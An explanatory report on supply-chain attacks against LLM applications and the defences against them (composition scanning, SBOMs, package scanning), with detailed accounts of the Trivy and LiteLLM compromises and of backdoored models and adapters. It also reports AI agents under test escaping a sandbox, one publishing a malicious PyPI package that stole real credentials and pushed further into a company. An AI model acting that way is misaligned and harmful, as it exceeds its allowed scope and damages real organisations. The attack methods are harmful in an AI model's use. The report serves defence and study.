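# Dependency scanning, package scanning and model signing as defences against supply-chain attacks on LLM applications

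## What an LLM application is built from and how it can be compromised

Developers use dependency scanning, package scanning and model signing to check other people's software and model files before an application goes into use. These checks defend against supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches a target by tampering with something the target takes from outside, such as a code library, a model or an update. An application's software supply chain consists of everything the application takes from outside, along with the people, accounts and machines that produce and deliver it.

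A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more of it. An application built on an LLM has the same supply chain as any other software, plus another for the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of an LLM system into eight stages, one of which is packaging and supply chain. The dangers it lists for that stage are tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code, manipulated tokenizers and vulnerable dependencies.

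Build-time controls are checks made before deployment to determine whether a component may be included in the application. A runtime filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, inspects prompts, answers and tool calls while the application is running, when every component is already part of it.

### An example application

An online shop might run a support assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The shop's staff would write the instructions to the model and a few hundred lines of code, and get the rest of the application from outside the shop.

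| Part | What it contributes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway library (Python) | Passes each question to a model and returns the answer | Its maintainers, through their account on a package registry |
| Open-weight model | Writes the answers | The laboratory that trained it, and whoever uploaded the copy that the shop downloads |
| LoRA adapter | Adjusts the model to the shop's products and tone | The contractor or stranger who trained it |
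| Filtering library | Screens questions and answers for abuse and leaks | Its maintainers, and the makers of any classifier model it uses |
| Container image | Bundles the operating-system files, Python and the libraries | The publisher of the base image, and the shop's build system |

The gateway lets the shop's code call many models through one interface. LiteLLM, a real gateway library, connects applications to more than 100 LLM providers, according to eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack*. The shop's gateway sends routine questions to a model on the shop's own servers and hard ones to a commercial provider, so it has to hold the provider's access key. Anyone who controls the gateway can read that key and every customer's message, which helps explain why criminals put malicious code into LiteLLM in March 2026.

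An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Along with the weights, a model artifact includes a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model processes), a chat template (which lays out a conversation in the format used in training) and sometimes code for loading the weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of retraining such a model. The trainer leaves a large table of weights W as it is and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product the application adds to it, up to a scaling factor:

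W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is therefore a small file that is easy to share, and it can change the model's answers while the base model's files stay as their publisher released them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat someone who supplies adapters as a different type of attacker from one who tampers with packages and model files.

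The shop installs the filtering library in the same way as the gateway, and the library runs with similar access. It can also be compromised, even though it is a security tool. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that the group behind the LiteLLM attack had earlier compromised the security tools Trivy and Checkmarx KICS to steal credentials.

A dependency is a package that an application needs. The gateway and the filtering library are direct dependencies, because the shop's code refers to them directly. The packages they need, and the packages those need in turn, are transitive dependencies. The shop may run dozens of these without anyone there knowing their names.

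### Registries, hubs, pipelines and hashes

A package is an archive of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Registries store packages for download. PyPI is the public registry for Python, and an installer such as pip downloads whatever package has the requested name there. Anyone can open a PyPI account and publish a package under any name that isn't taken.

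Model hubs such as Hugging Face do the same job for models, datasets and adapters. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a list of LLM risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warns that published models come with no strong evidence of their origin. Publishers describe their models in model cards, but a card does not prove who made the files, and an attacker can take over a supplier's account or create a similar-looking one. Attackers can also exploit services that merge models or convert them between formats. OWASP cites the security company HiddenLayer, which showed how an attacker could use a conversion service to put malware into a publicly available model.

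The shop's build pipeline (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery) automatically fetches these parts, tests them, packs them into the container image and publishes the result. To do this, it often stores passwords for registries and cloud accounts. The maintainers of the gateway library have a pipeline too, and an attacker who steals a registry password from it can publish a new version of the library under their name.

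A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing any byte of the file gives a different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the shop records the hash of the gateway release it tested, its pipeline can reject any release with a different hash. Fixing a component to an exact version and hash in this way is called pinning. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the shop recorded the hash, but the file could already have been unsafe then.

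Version labels give less assurance than hashes, because their owner can point them at different code. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that in March 2026 attackers used a compromised service account at Aqua Security, the company that makes Trivy, to repoint 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action at malicious code. Trivy-action runs the Trivy scanner inside other people's build pipelines. Pipelines that requested it by one of those tags received the malicious code with no change to their own settings, while any that requested it by the hash of a particular revision would have kept receiving the old code.

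### When a component's code can run

Third-party code can run during installation, loading or import, inference, or a later update. A check can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful code runs.

Installing a Python package can run code as well as copy files. Many packages come as wheels, a ready-built format that the installer simply unpacks. With a source distribution, the installer may have to run a build script that came inside the package, and that script can do whatever the user who ran the install command could do. Building a container image also involves running commands. Malicious code that runs during installation or a build may finish its work before the assistant answers its first question, and it often runs in the build pipeline, which holds passwords.

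Importing a Python library runs the top-level statements in its files. Python also runs certain lines in .pth files each time it starts, even if the program never imports the package that installed them. Loading a model can also run code. Some weight formats contain instructions that the loader executes, and some models come with Python files that the loader will run if the operator permits it.

At inference, the model turns a question into an answer. The computer only multiplies and adds the weights, so they cannot open a file or a network connection unless there is a bug in the software that reads them. The code around the weights can do both, and the gateway, the filter and the chat template all run on each request. If the shop connects the model to a function that issues refunds, the model's output also determines when that function runs and how much it refunds. Loading can also happen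 while the application is in service. OWASP points out that vLLM and OpenLLM, two programs for serving models, let an operator download an adapter and apply it to a model that is already deployed. An adapter added this way can miss every check in the build pipeline.

An update repeats installation and loading with different files, often on a schedule and with nobody watching. *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), on ramimac.me, gives a transcript of an August 2026 press conference at which an FBI official described how the group behind the Trivy attack hid malicious code in routine downloads of widely used development tools. What the shop established about one version of its gateway is evidence about that version only.

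### A known flaw, malicious code and altered behaviour

Most software vulnerabilities are mistakes by maintainers who meant no harm. When someone reports one, a public database gives it an identifier that a scanner can look up. OWASP's examples include OpenAI's first data breach, which it attributes to a vulnerable Python library, and the ShadowRay attacks on Ray, a framework that many vendors use to manage AI infrastructure. Such a flaw does no damage until someone triggers it, and the application may never use the part of the library that contains it. Upgrading to a newer version usually fixes the flaw.

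Malicious code in a component needs no such opening, because somebody put it there on purpose and it acts as soon as it runs. No database lists it when it first appears. OWASP gives the example of a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a library for building and running machine-learning models. Developers downloaded the dependency from PyPI with malware inside. Installing a clean version afterwards does not undo the harm, because the code may already have sent out every password it could reach, and the shop has to replace those too.

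An attacker may make a model give chosen answers by changing only the numbers in its file, which still loads properly and contains no programming mistake or malicious instruction. PoisonGPT, a model designed to give false answers to specific prompts, passed benchmarks and answered normally in most contexts, according to SC Media. Altered behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. For example, the shop's adapter might answer ten thousand questions correctly and then promise a refund to anyone who types a certain phrase.

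OWASP's 2025 entry calls models "binary black boxes" and says that static inspection (examining the files without running them) offers little assurance about them. This is truer of altered behaviour than of malicious code in a model file, which a scanner can at least look for. One model can contain both. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker exploits demand for WizardLM, a model no longer available from its original publisher, by uploading a fake under the same name that contains both malware and backdoors, and removing the malware would leave the backdoors in place.

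### How OWASP ranks the risk

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that OWASP's LLM list covers LLM software the way its older Top 10 covers web applications. The supply-chain entry ranked fifth in the 2023–24 edition (OWASP's *LLM05*), third in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

The 2025 entry covers outdated packages, unclear licences, abandoned models, weak evidence of a model's origin, malicious adapters, and tampering with models on phones and other devices. Its ten recommendations include scanning for and patching known vulnerabilities, keeping a signed inventory of components, and using signatures and file hashes to make up for the weak evidence of origin. It also recommends deliberately attacking a model before adopting it, but notes that someone can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks.

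The 2026 entry covers much of the same ground. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, it includes third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts alongside conventional software dependencies. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the entry also includes failures of trust in artifacts.

The bigger change is in how OWASP ranked the entries. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that for the edition of 4 August 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 of them (86%) detailed enough to sort. The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders argued that one noisy year of data should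 not outweigh practitioners' judgement, but that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

A fall from third to fourth under this method is weak evidence that supply-chain attacks matter less. Excessive agency, the risk from models with more permissions or autonomy than their task needs, rose from sixth to third and pushed them down a place. The incident counts are also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, in which text that reaches a model changes its behaviour against the developer's intention, came first overall but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible but difficult to test,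 since the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

Vulnerability databases call for caution on supply chains for a different reason. They exist mainly to record flaws, so they probably cover vulnerable libraries better than malicious packages, and altered models worst of all. They do sometimes record attacks, though, such as the Trivy campaign, which received the identifier CVE-2026-33634.

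The scope of the list has narrowed too. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the list now treats the model as a component inside an application, and that a separate OWASP list covers models that can call tools and carry memory between sessions. The shop's assistant would need both lists as soon as it could issue refunds. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) quotes Wilson's advice to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. The advice is sensible, but those controls are also software, and the shop gets much of that software from the same registries as its gateway.

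### Who attacks

The best-documented recent case involves criminals. On 26 August 2026, Australian authorities charged two men over their alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. US prosecutors then announced an indictment of one of them, ThePrint reported. Police estimate that the campaign potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and that the group took more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. No court has tested these figures. Police say the malicious code collected credentials from whoever installed it, and the group then used them to pose as legitimate users and enter other networks. A police commander told reporters that such access can be sold to other criminals or used for ransom.

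State groups use the same route. On 3 August 2026, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon had attributed a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group. Security companies track the group under names including Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. Amazon also warned that generative AI was helping the group disguise malware inside software that millions of developers use every week.

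In July 2026 AI agents under test joined the list. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the hub from which a shop like the one in the example would fetch its model. In response, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

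One of the three was a supply-chain attack. Claude Mythos 5 was working on an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model found the company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It registered an email address, used that to open a PyPI account, and published a malicious package under the missing package's name. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then wrongly concluded that everything around it was simulated.

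The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to scan them for malware. When the scanner installed the package, the hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model then used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of the behaviour it wants.

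## The case for software composition analysis

Software composition analysis (SCA) lists an application's components and checks them against records of known vulnerabilities and licences. It matters because nobody can patch a component they do not know they ship. The usual example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that became public in December 2021. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) reports that it affected hundreds of millions of devices and 93% of enterprise cloud environments. Many organisations were running the library only because another package had included it as a dependency, so their staff had to find it before they could replace it.

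*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 890 vulnerabilities in packages that LLM projects use and found that maintainers had fixed 68.9% of them before disclosure. In those cases, users only need to learn that their version is old and install a newer one. OWASP recommends keeping an inventory partly because it helps teams react quickly to newly disclosed flaws. It also recommends the same scanning and patching in development environments that hold sensitive data.

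### From a lockfile to an alert

A scan starts with the files in which developers declare their dependencies. A manifest, such as requirements.txt in Python, names the direct dependencies and often gives a range of acceptable versions for each. A lockfile records the exact version of every package the installer selected, both direct and transitive.

Scanners do much worse with a manifest alone than with a lockfile. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, on OpenAI's gym library. Its requirements.txt listed 15 packages, and both tools detected only the five with an exact version number. With a generated lockfile, both tools found the same 32 packages.

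The scanner uses the lockfile to build a dependency graph, which shows which packages require which others. In the shop's support assistant, the gateway library might require an HTTP client, which in turn requires version 2.3.1 of a small package, here called examplepkg. Nobody at the shop chose examplepkg, and the manifest doesn't mention it.

The scanner then gives each package an unambiguous name, commonly a package URL, in this case pkg:pypi/examplepkg@2.3.1, which contains the registry, name and version. The registry matters because PyPI and npm (the main JavaScript registry) can hold unrelated packages with the same name. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) commonly uses an older scheme that names a vendor and a product. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) explains that this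 scheme works well for finished products but translates poorly to individual libraries.

The scanner then matches the packages against advisories. The CVE system gives publicly disclosed flaws shared identifiers, and the NVD adds severity scores and product names to about 330,000 of these records. GitHub's advisory database is smaller, at 25,000 to 30,000 entries, but it lists affected packages and versions directly. The Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) combines records from several sources in the same package-by-package form. Because the databases overlap, a scanner has to detect when two identifiers refer to the same flaw.

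Suppose an advisory for examplepkg covers versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.3.4. The scanner has to decide whether

2.0.0 ≤ 2.3.1 < 2.3.4

It compares the numbers from left to right. Against the upper limit, the first two numbers match and the third is lower (1 against 4), so the installed version is affected. Version 2.3.10 would be safe, although it comes before 2.3.4 in alphabetical order. A test release such as 2.3.4rc1 is harder to classify. It comes before 2.3.4, so it falls inside the range. But Mandl and colleagues note that some tools count such releases as affected, while others ignore them unless the advisory names them.

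The alert lists 2.3.4 as the version to upgrade to. If the HTTP client allows any 2.x version, the shop can regenerate its lockfile and run its tests. If the client requires exactly 2.3.1, the shop has to wait for the client's maintainers to relax that requirement, or override it and accept responsibility for anything that breaks.

### Deciding which alerts matter

Most scanners rank alerts by severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage they could do. Severity is different from likelihood, which the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates as the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. A team short of time might reasonably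 fix a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 that appears in CISA's catalogue before one with a score of 9.8 that nobody seems to be exploiting.

Reachability analysis checks whether the application can run the flawed code. The tool starts from the application's functions, follows the calls they make into other packages, and looks for a path to the flawed function. If the flaw in examplepkg is in a function that unpacks archives, and the HTTP client only calls another function that reads headers, there is no path and the alert can wait.

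The tool needs to know which function contains the flaw. Go's vulnerability database records this in a structured field. Zhou and colleagues report that for other languages the information is usually hard to find in the text of the advisory, and developers of major SBOM tools told them that extracting it at scale is an unsolved problem.

A path also doesn't prove that an attacker can use the flaw, because exploitation may depend on the application's configuration or environment. A missing path doesn't prove safety either, because programs sometimes choose which function to call while running, and an analysis of the source code can miss such calls. Zhou and colleagues left dynamic code loading out of their study. An assistant that selects tools by name from a model's output works in a somewhat similar way, so the shop should be careful about dismissing alerts just because the analysis found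 no path.

The last step is a rule in the build pipeline. The shop might fail any build that contains a flaw scored 7 or higher for which a fix exists, unless someone has recorded a reason to let it through. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for such records, and can mark a product as not affected because, for instance, the vulnerable code is unreachable. As Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX only communicates this judgement, and somebody still has to make it correctly.

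The shop should also check its dependencies against advisories again after deployment, because new advisories are still published for versions that passed every check at build time.

### SBOMs, AI-BOMs and the Cyber Resilience Act

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It gives each component's name and version, and usually its supplier, licence and hash, along with the relations between components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Zhou and colleagues found that Syft and Trivy put the same content into either format, so the completeness of the list matters more than the choice of format.

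An AI-BOM also lists models, datasets and adapters. For the support assistant, it would record the open-weight model's publisher and the hash of the revision in use, the LoRA adapter and the model it modifies, the data the contractor used to train the adapter, and any classifier inside the filtering library. Package URLs can also identify Hugging Face models, with a revision hash in place of the version number. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, and SPDX 3.0 has AI and dataset profiles.

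In its 2025 entry, OWASP calls AI-BOMs an emerging area and suggests starting with CycloneDX. AI-BOMs are harder to produce automatically than ordinary SBOMs. An installer records the packages it fetched, but no comparable file shows what a contractor used as training data, so the training-data field in an AI-BOM is only as reliable as the contractor's account.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make component lists (SBOMs) mandatory for products with digital elements from December 2027, according to *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026). The duty falls on manufacturers that place these products on the EU market. The shop runs its assistant for its own customers and doesn't sell the software, so it would probably receive SBOMs from its commercial suppliers more often than it would have to write one.

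As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the list to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, in a common machine-readable format. A supplier could meet that minimum and still leave out a package like examplepkg, which sits two levels further down. Customers who want to check the whole product against advisories will have to ask for a fuller list.

### What two studies found in LLM software

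Liu and colleagues studied 52 open-source LLM repositories on GitHub. They identified 482 packages from the import statements in the code, 388 of them from outside Python's standard library. They then looked up each package's vulnerabilities in a database run by the security company Snyk. Of the 33 repositories with a dependency file, 25 (75.8%) named at least one version or range of versions with a known vulnerability. The repositories specified 22 versions or ranges of the widely used transformers library, 18 of which had a known vulnerability.

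The 75.8% figure probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues counted a version range as vulnerable if any version inside it was, although a fresh installation of "4.0 or later" would normally fetch the newest release. They also didn't test whether a repository used the flawed code. The figure for exact versions is more reliable, and 19.8% of these had known flaws, against 28.5% of the looser ranges. Pinning an exact version prevents unexpected changes, but it also blocks fixes until someone updates the pinned version. The repository for StarCoder, a code-writing model, pinned two flawed packages, tqdm 4.65.0 and transformers 4.28.1.

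TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71%. Few maintainers seemed to be watching for vulnerabilities, since only nine of the 52 repositories had merged any code change that addressed one. Most of those changes upgraded a dependency, and half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the release of the fixed version. But many of these repositories hold research code published alongside a model, and on average they date from 2021, so a company that maintains a live application might do better.

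*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers software closer to the shop's. It draws on 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM-related terms. These affected 133 packages, 84 of which, including vLLM, LangChain and the LiteLLM gateway, exist mainly to run or coordinate models.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of programming weakness specific to LLMs, so the existing SCA databases and matching methods work on LLM packages without any change. The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data and may run an attacker's code. Of the 162 advisories for PyPI packages, 100 were of high or critical severity. Maintainers had resolved 132 of the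 162 by the time the researchers collected the data, so an alert for any of the other 30 could not have pointed to a fix.

The same study also shows that advisories have no field for whether an attacker can reach a flaw through a model. The researchers had to read documentation for all 133 packages to find out which were LLM software. They labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand using OWASP's 2025 list, and 37 fitted more than one category. In one case, text in a prompt shaped the arguments that the model passed to a tool, which passed them to something that executed commands.

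A general severity score cannot account for how a particular shop has connected its model. If customers' messages can influence what reaches a flawed function in the gateway or the refund tool, the shop has good reason to treat the flaw as more urgent than its score suggests.

### How far the tools disagree

In a 2021 comparison cited in *Software Dark Matter* (2026), Imtiaz and colleagues found that nine SCA tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. They advised against relying on any single scanner. Tools can disagree because they list different components or because they match the same components to different vulnerabilities, and later studies have tested these two causes separately.

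Prado and colleagues generated fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, then checked how many of the packages in each lockfile three SBOM generators reported. One generator, cdxgen, covered at least 98.7% of the packages in both languages. Syft covered all of the Rust packages but only 43.8% of the JavaScript ones. Trivy covered 83.9% of the Rust packages and 32.7% of the JavaScript ones.

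Part of this comes from different views of what belongs in an SBOM. The researchers counted everything in the lockfile, including packages that developers use only for testing or building, so a tool designed to leave those out gets a lower score. Prado and colleagues trace most of the differences to such assumptions and want the standards to settle them. More worryingly, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM when there was no lockfile. An empty SBOM generates no alerts, and a carelessly built pipeline could report that as a clean result.

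Zhou and colleagues found that, given lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, Syft and Trivy agreed perfectly with each other and with the lockfiles. For Rust, this conflicts with the other study, in which Trivy missed about a sixth of the packages. The difference may be because the two studies used different versions of the tools, and because Zhou and colleagues looked only at files in a project's top folder.

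A more basic problem with Python, the language of the shop's assistant, is that many repositories have no lockfile. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only 23 of the 243 Python repositories had one, and the researchers' script could generate one for just 42 of the other 220. They attribute the script's low success rate to the variety of Python build tools and their decision to use only Poetry. The shop can avoid the problem by creating a lockfile when it builds the assistant and storing it with the code.

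Mandl and colleagues tested the matching on 28 March 2026 by giving five tools identical lists of packages with 1,000 known vulnerability entries, 250 each from the Python, JavaScript, Java and .NET registries. Recall is the share of those entries that a tool found.

| Tool | Recall, all four registries | Recall, PyPI | PyPI findings outside the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 0.96 | 0.94 | 90 |
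| GitHub Advisory Database | 0.95 | 0.86 | 320 |
| Dependency-Track | 0.91 | 0.69 | 89 |
| Snyk | 0.90 | 0.95 | 119 |
| OSS Index | 0.61 | 0.78 | 172 |

The reference list came from OSV, so a finding outside it isn't necessarily false. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results would change as the databases change. Even so, the Python results should concern anyone who relies on one tool. Dependency-Track found every Java entry but missed 78 of the 250 Python ones. A team choosing a scanner should check its record on the language the team uses, and a second scanner with different data is an inexpensive way to catch what the first one misses.

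### Unreported flaws and bundled code

SCA cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, so daily scans could miss one for more than four years. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the median time from the first affected release to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

Advisories tend to appear later than the fixes they describe. Imtiaz and colleagues found a median lag of 17 days, according to *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026). During that time, an attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while scanners have no advisory to match against.

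Defenders of SCA can accept all of this. They value the list of components most on the day a vulnerability is disclosed, when a team with stored SBOMs can search them in minutes instead of inspecting its applications one at a time. Updating without waiting for alerts would shorten the 17-day gap, but would also bring in new and possibly malicious releases sooner. Package scanning is meant to find malicious code before anyone reports it.

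Bundled code is a harder problem, because a scan can miss even a publicly known flaw in it. A maintainer may copy another project's source into their own package, or ship a compiled C library inside a Python wheel, and neither needs an entry in the lockfile. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) describes tests in which SCA tools were inconsistent in how they handled vulnerable code that appeared under a different component name. The tests used Java projects and a single vulnerability, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

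Container images can also hide components. *Software Dark Matter* reports that many popular images contain manually installed software that common SBOM generators miss. The shop can reduce this risk by scanning the finished image as well as the lockfile, and by choosing a base image whose publisher lists its contents. For copied source code, the shop depends largely on maintainers to declare what they copied.

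### Too many alerts

In the samples that researchers have checked by hand, most alerts did not matter. Zhou and colleagues examined 113 alerts across 16 repositories and could confirm only nine. Ten of the false alarms came from one Ruby project that used activesupport, a large library from the Rails web framework. Almost all of these concerned attacks over HTTP, and the project never loaded the modules involved.

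Shi and colleagues found a higher share of genuine problems. Security experts labelled 75 cases in which a known flaw in a dependency might affect a real project, and judged that it did in 22 (29.3%). In 38 of the other 53, the project could not reach the flawed code. The researchers started from popular projects whose developers had already proposed a change in response to the flaw, which may have raised the share of serious cases. Neither study gives a reliable rate for alerts in general, but both support the complaint that matching by version alone produces mostly false alarms.

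Shi and colleagues' annotators spent about half an hour on each case, and at that pace one person would need about 56 hours to review the 113 alerts. People who have to dismiss many alerts also start to ignore them, including the few that matter.

Reachability analysis is the main way to reduce false alerts. Zhou and colleagues removed alerts for functions that the code never called, which cut 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine genuine ones. In 12 Go projects, where the database names the flawed functions, an automated version cut 121 alerts to 31. *Software Supply Chain Smells* cites a study by Mir and colleagues, which found that fewer than 1% of Java packages had a call path to vulnerable code. These results are encouraging, but most of the shop's Python advisories lack the function names that made automation possible in Go.

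LLM agents might fill that gap by reading the advisory and the code as an analyst would. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 87.9% of the affected projects, at about 60 cents a case, and 76.3% of the projects it flagged were actually affected. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but identified only 72.7% of the affected projects, which means missing six in every 22. Newer models may do better, but for now agents seem more useful for deciding which alerts a person reads first than for closing alerts.

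Upgrading the package is the simpler response to many alerts. If upgrading examplepkg to 2.3.4 takes a few minutes and the assistant's tests still pass, the shop gains little from spending half an hour proving the upgrade was unnecessary. Careful analysis is worth the time when an upgrade breaks something or no fix exists.

### Models without advisories

Advisory databases identify software by package and version, which works for a programming mistake that one release introduces and another removes. This approach does not work for a model whose weights cause it to give false answers to certain questions, because no standard advisory covers such a model and there may be no corrected version to install.

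SCA can still protect the software around the weights. Liu and colleagues point to CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. An attacker could craft a weights file that ran their code when a developer loaded it using a method that people had thought safe. A scanner would flag the vulnerable PyTorch version, whichever model the organisation planned to load.

An AI-BOM helps after somebody discovers a bad model or adapter by other means. If a researcher reports that the contractor's adapter contains a backdoor, a company with dozens of applications can search its AI-BOMs for the adapter's hash and find every copy. Until then, the entry for that adapter would look like any other, with a correct name, publisher and hash.

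## The case for scanning packages for malicious code

A new malicious release passes software composition analysis (SCA) because no advisory covers it yet. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI. OSV now has an advisory covering both, which Schaumann circulated on a security mailing list on 25 March in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026). A scan of the shop's lockfile in the first hour after the upload would have had no advisory to match.

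Package scanning examines the package itself, so it can reject a release that nobody has reported as malicious. In the shop's build pipeline, the scanner would run between download and installation.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). People create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day. In the LiteLLM attack, however, the malware was inside a real package that many people already used. Datadog Security Labs says the same of telnyx, a telephony package that the same group compromised three days later.

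### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through the Trivy scanner. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build pipeline in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

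On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved the version tags of trivy-action and its companion tool, setup-trivy, to malicious code. They also used Trivy's release system to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The altered trivy-action first collected passwords, keys and tokens from the machine and sent them to the attackers. It then ran the real scan, so the pipeline finished normally and its owner saw the expected results.

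The attackers copied the author names, dates and messages of the original revisions to make the project's history look ordinary, but the forged revisions lacked the originals' signatures. Some were dated 2021 or 2022 but directly followed a revision made in March 2026. Aqua contained the attack that evening, but advises anyone who ran trivy-action before 05:40 the next morning to treat their credentials as stolen. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more malicious Trivy images.

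LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy for security scans. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses that let the attackers go further. The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it, every step ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM's packages and container images. A compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and could read all of those credentials. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers got the token for publishing to PyPI this way.

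The attackers used that token to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, without needing to change LiteLLM's source code. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the file that runs LiteLLM as a proxy server. It ran only when a program imported that part of the package, so it did not run for developers who used LiteLLM purely as a library. The report adds that version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth start-up file, so its malicious code ran whenever Python started.

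Both versions stole credentials. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the second version searched for cloud passwords, private keys, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. It also tried to install a lasting backdoor. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, it tried to read all the stored secrets and install the backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

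The attacker would have stolen the access key for the shop's commercial model provider from its gateway, along with any database password stored alongside the key. A runtime filter would not have detected the theft, because it involved no prompt or answer.

### Who noticed

The attack came to light because the malware had a bug. According to InfoQ (2026), it was found by Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its AI research product. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, a plug-in for his code editor fetched version 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency. The start-up file launched a second Python process, which ran the start-up file again and launched a third. After about 11,000 processes, his laptop had frozen and he forced it to restart.

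FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the investigator's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code at first wrongly blamed runaway processes from ordinary development tools, including itself, and told him that the pattern of encoded instructions he had seen was not malware. He kept asking, and by 11:40 it had found the start-up file inside the LiteLLM package. At 11:58 he confirmed that PyPI was still serving the malicious version and emailed PyPI's security team.

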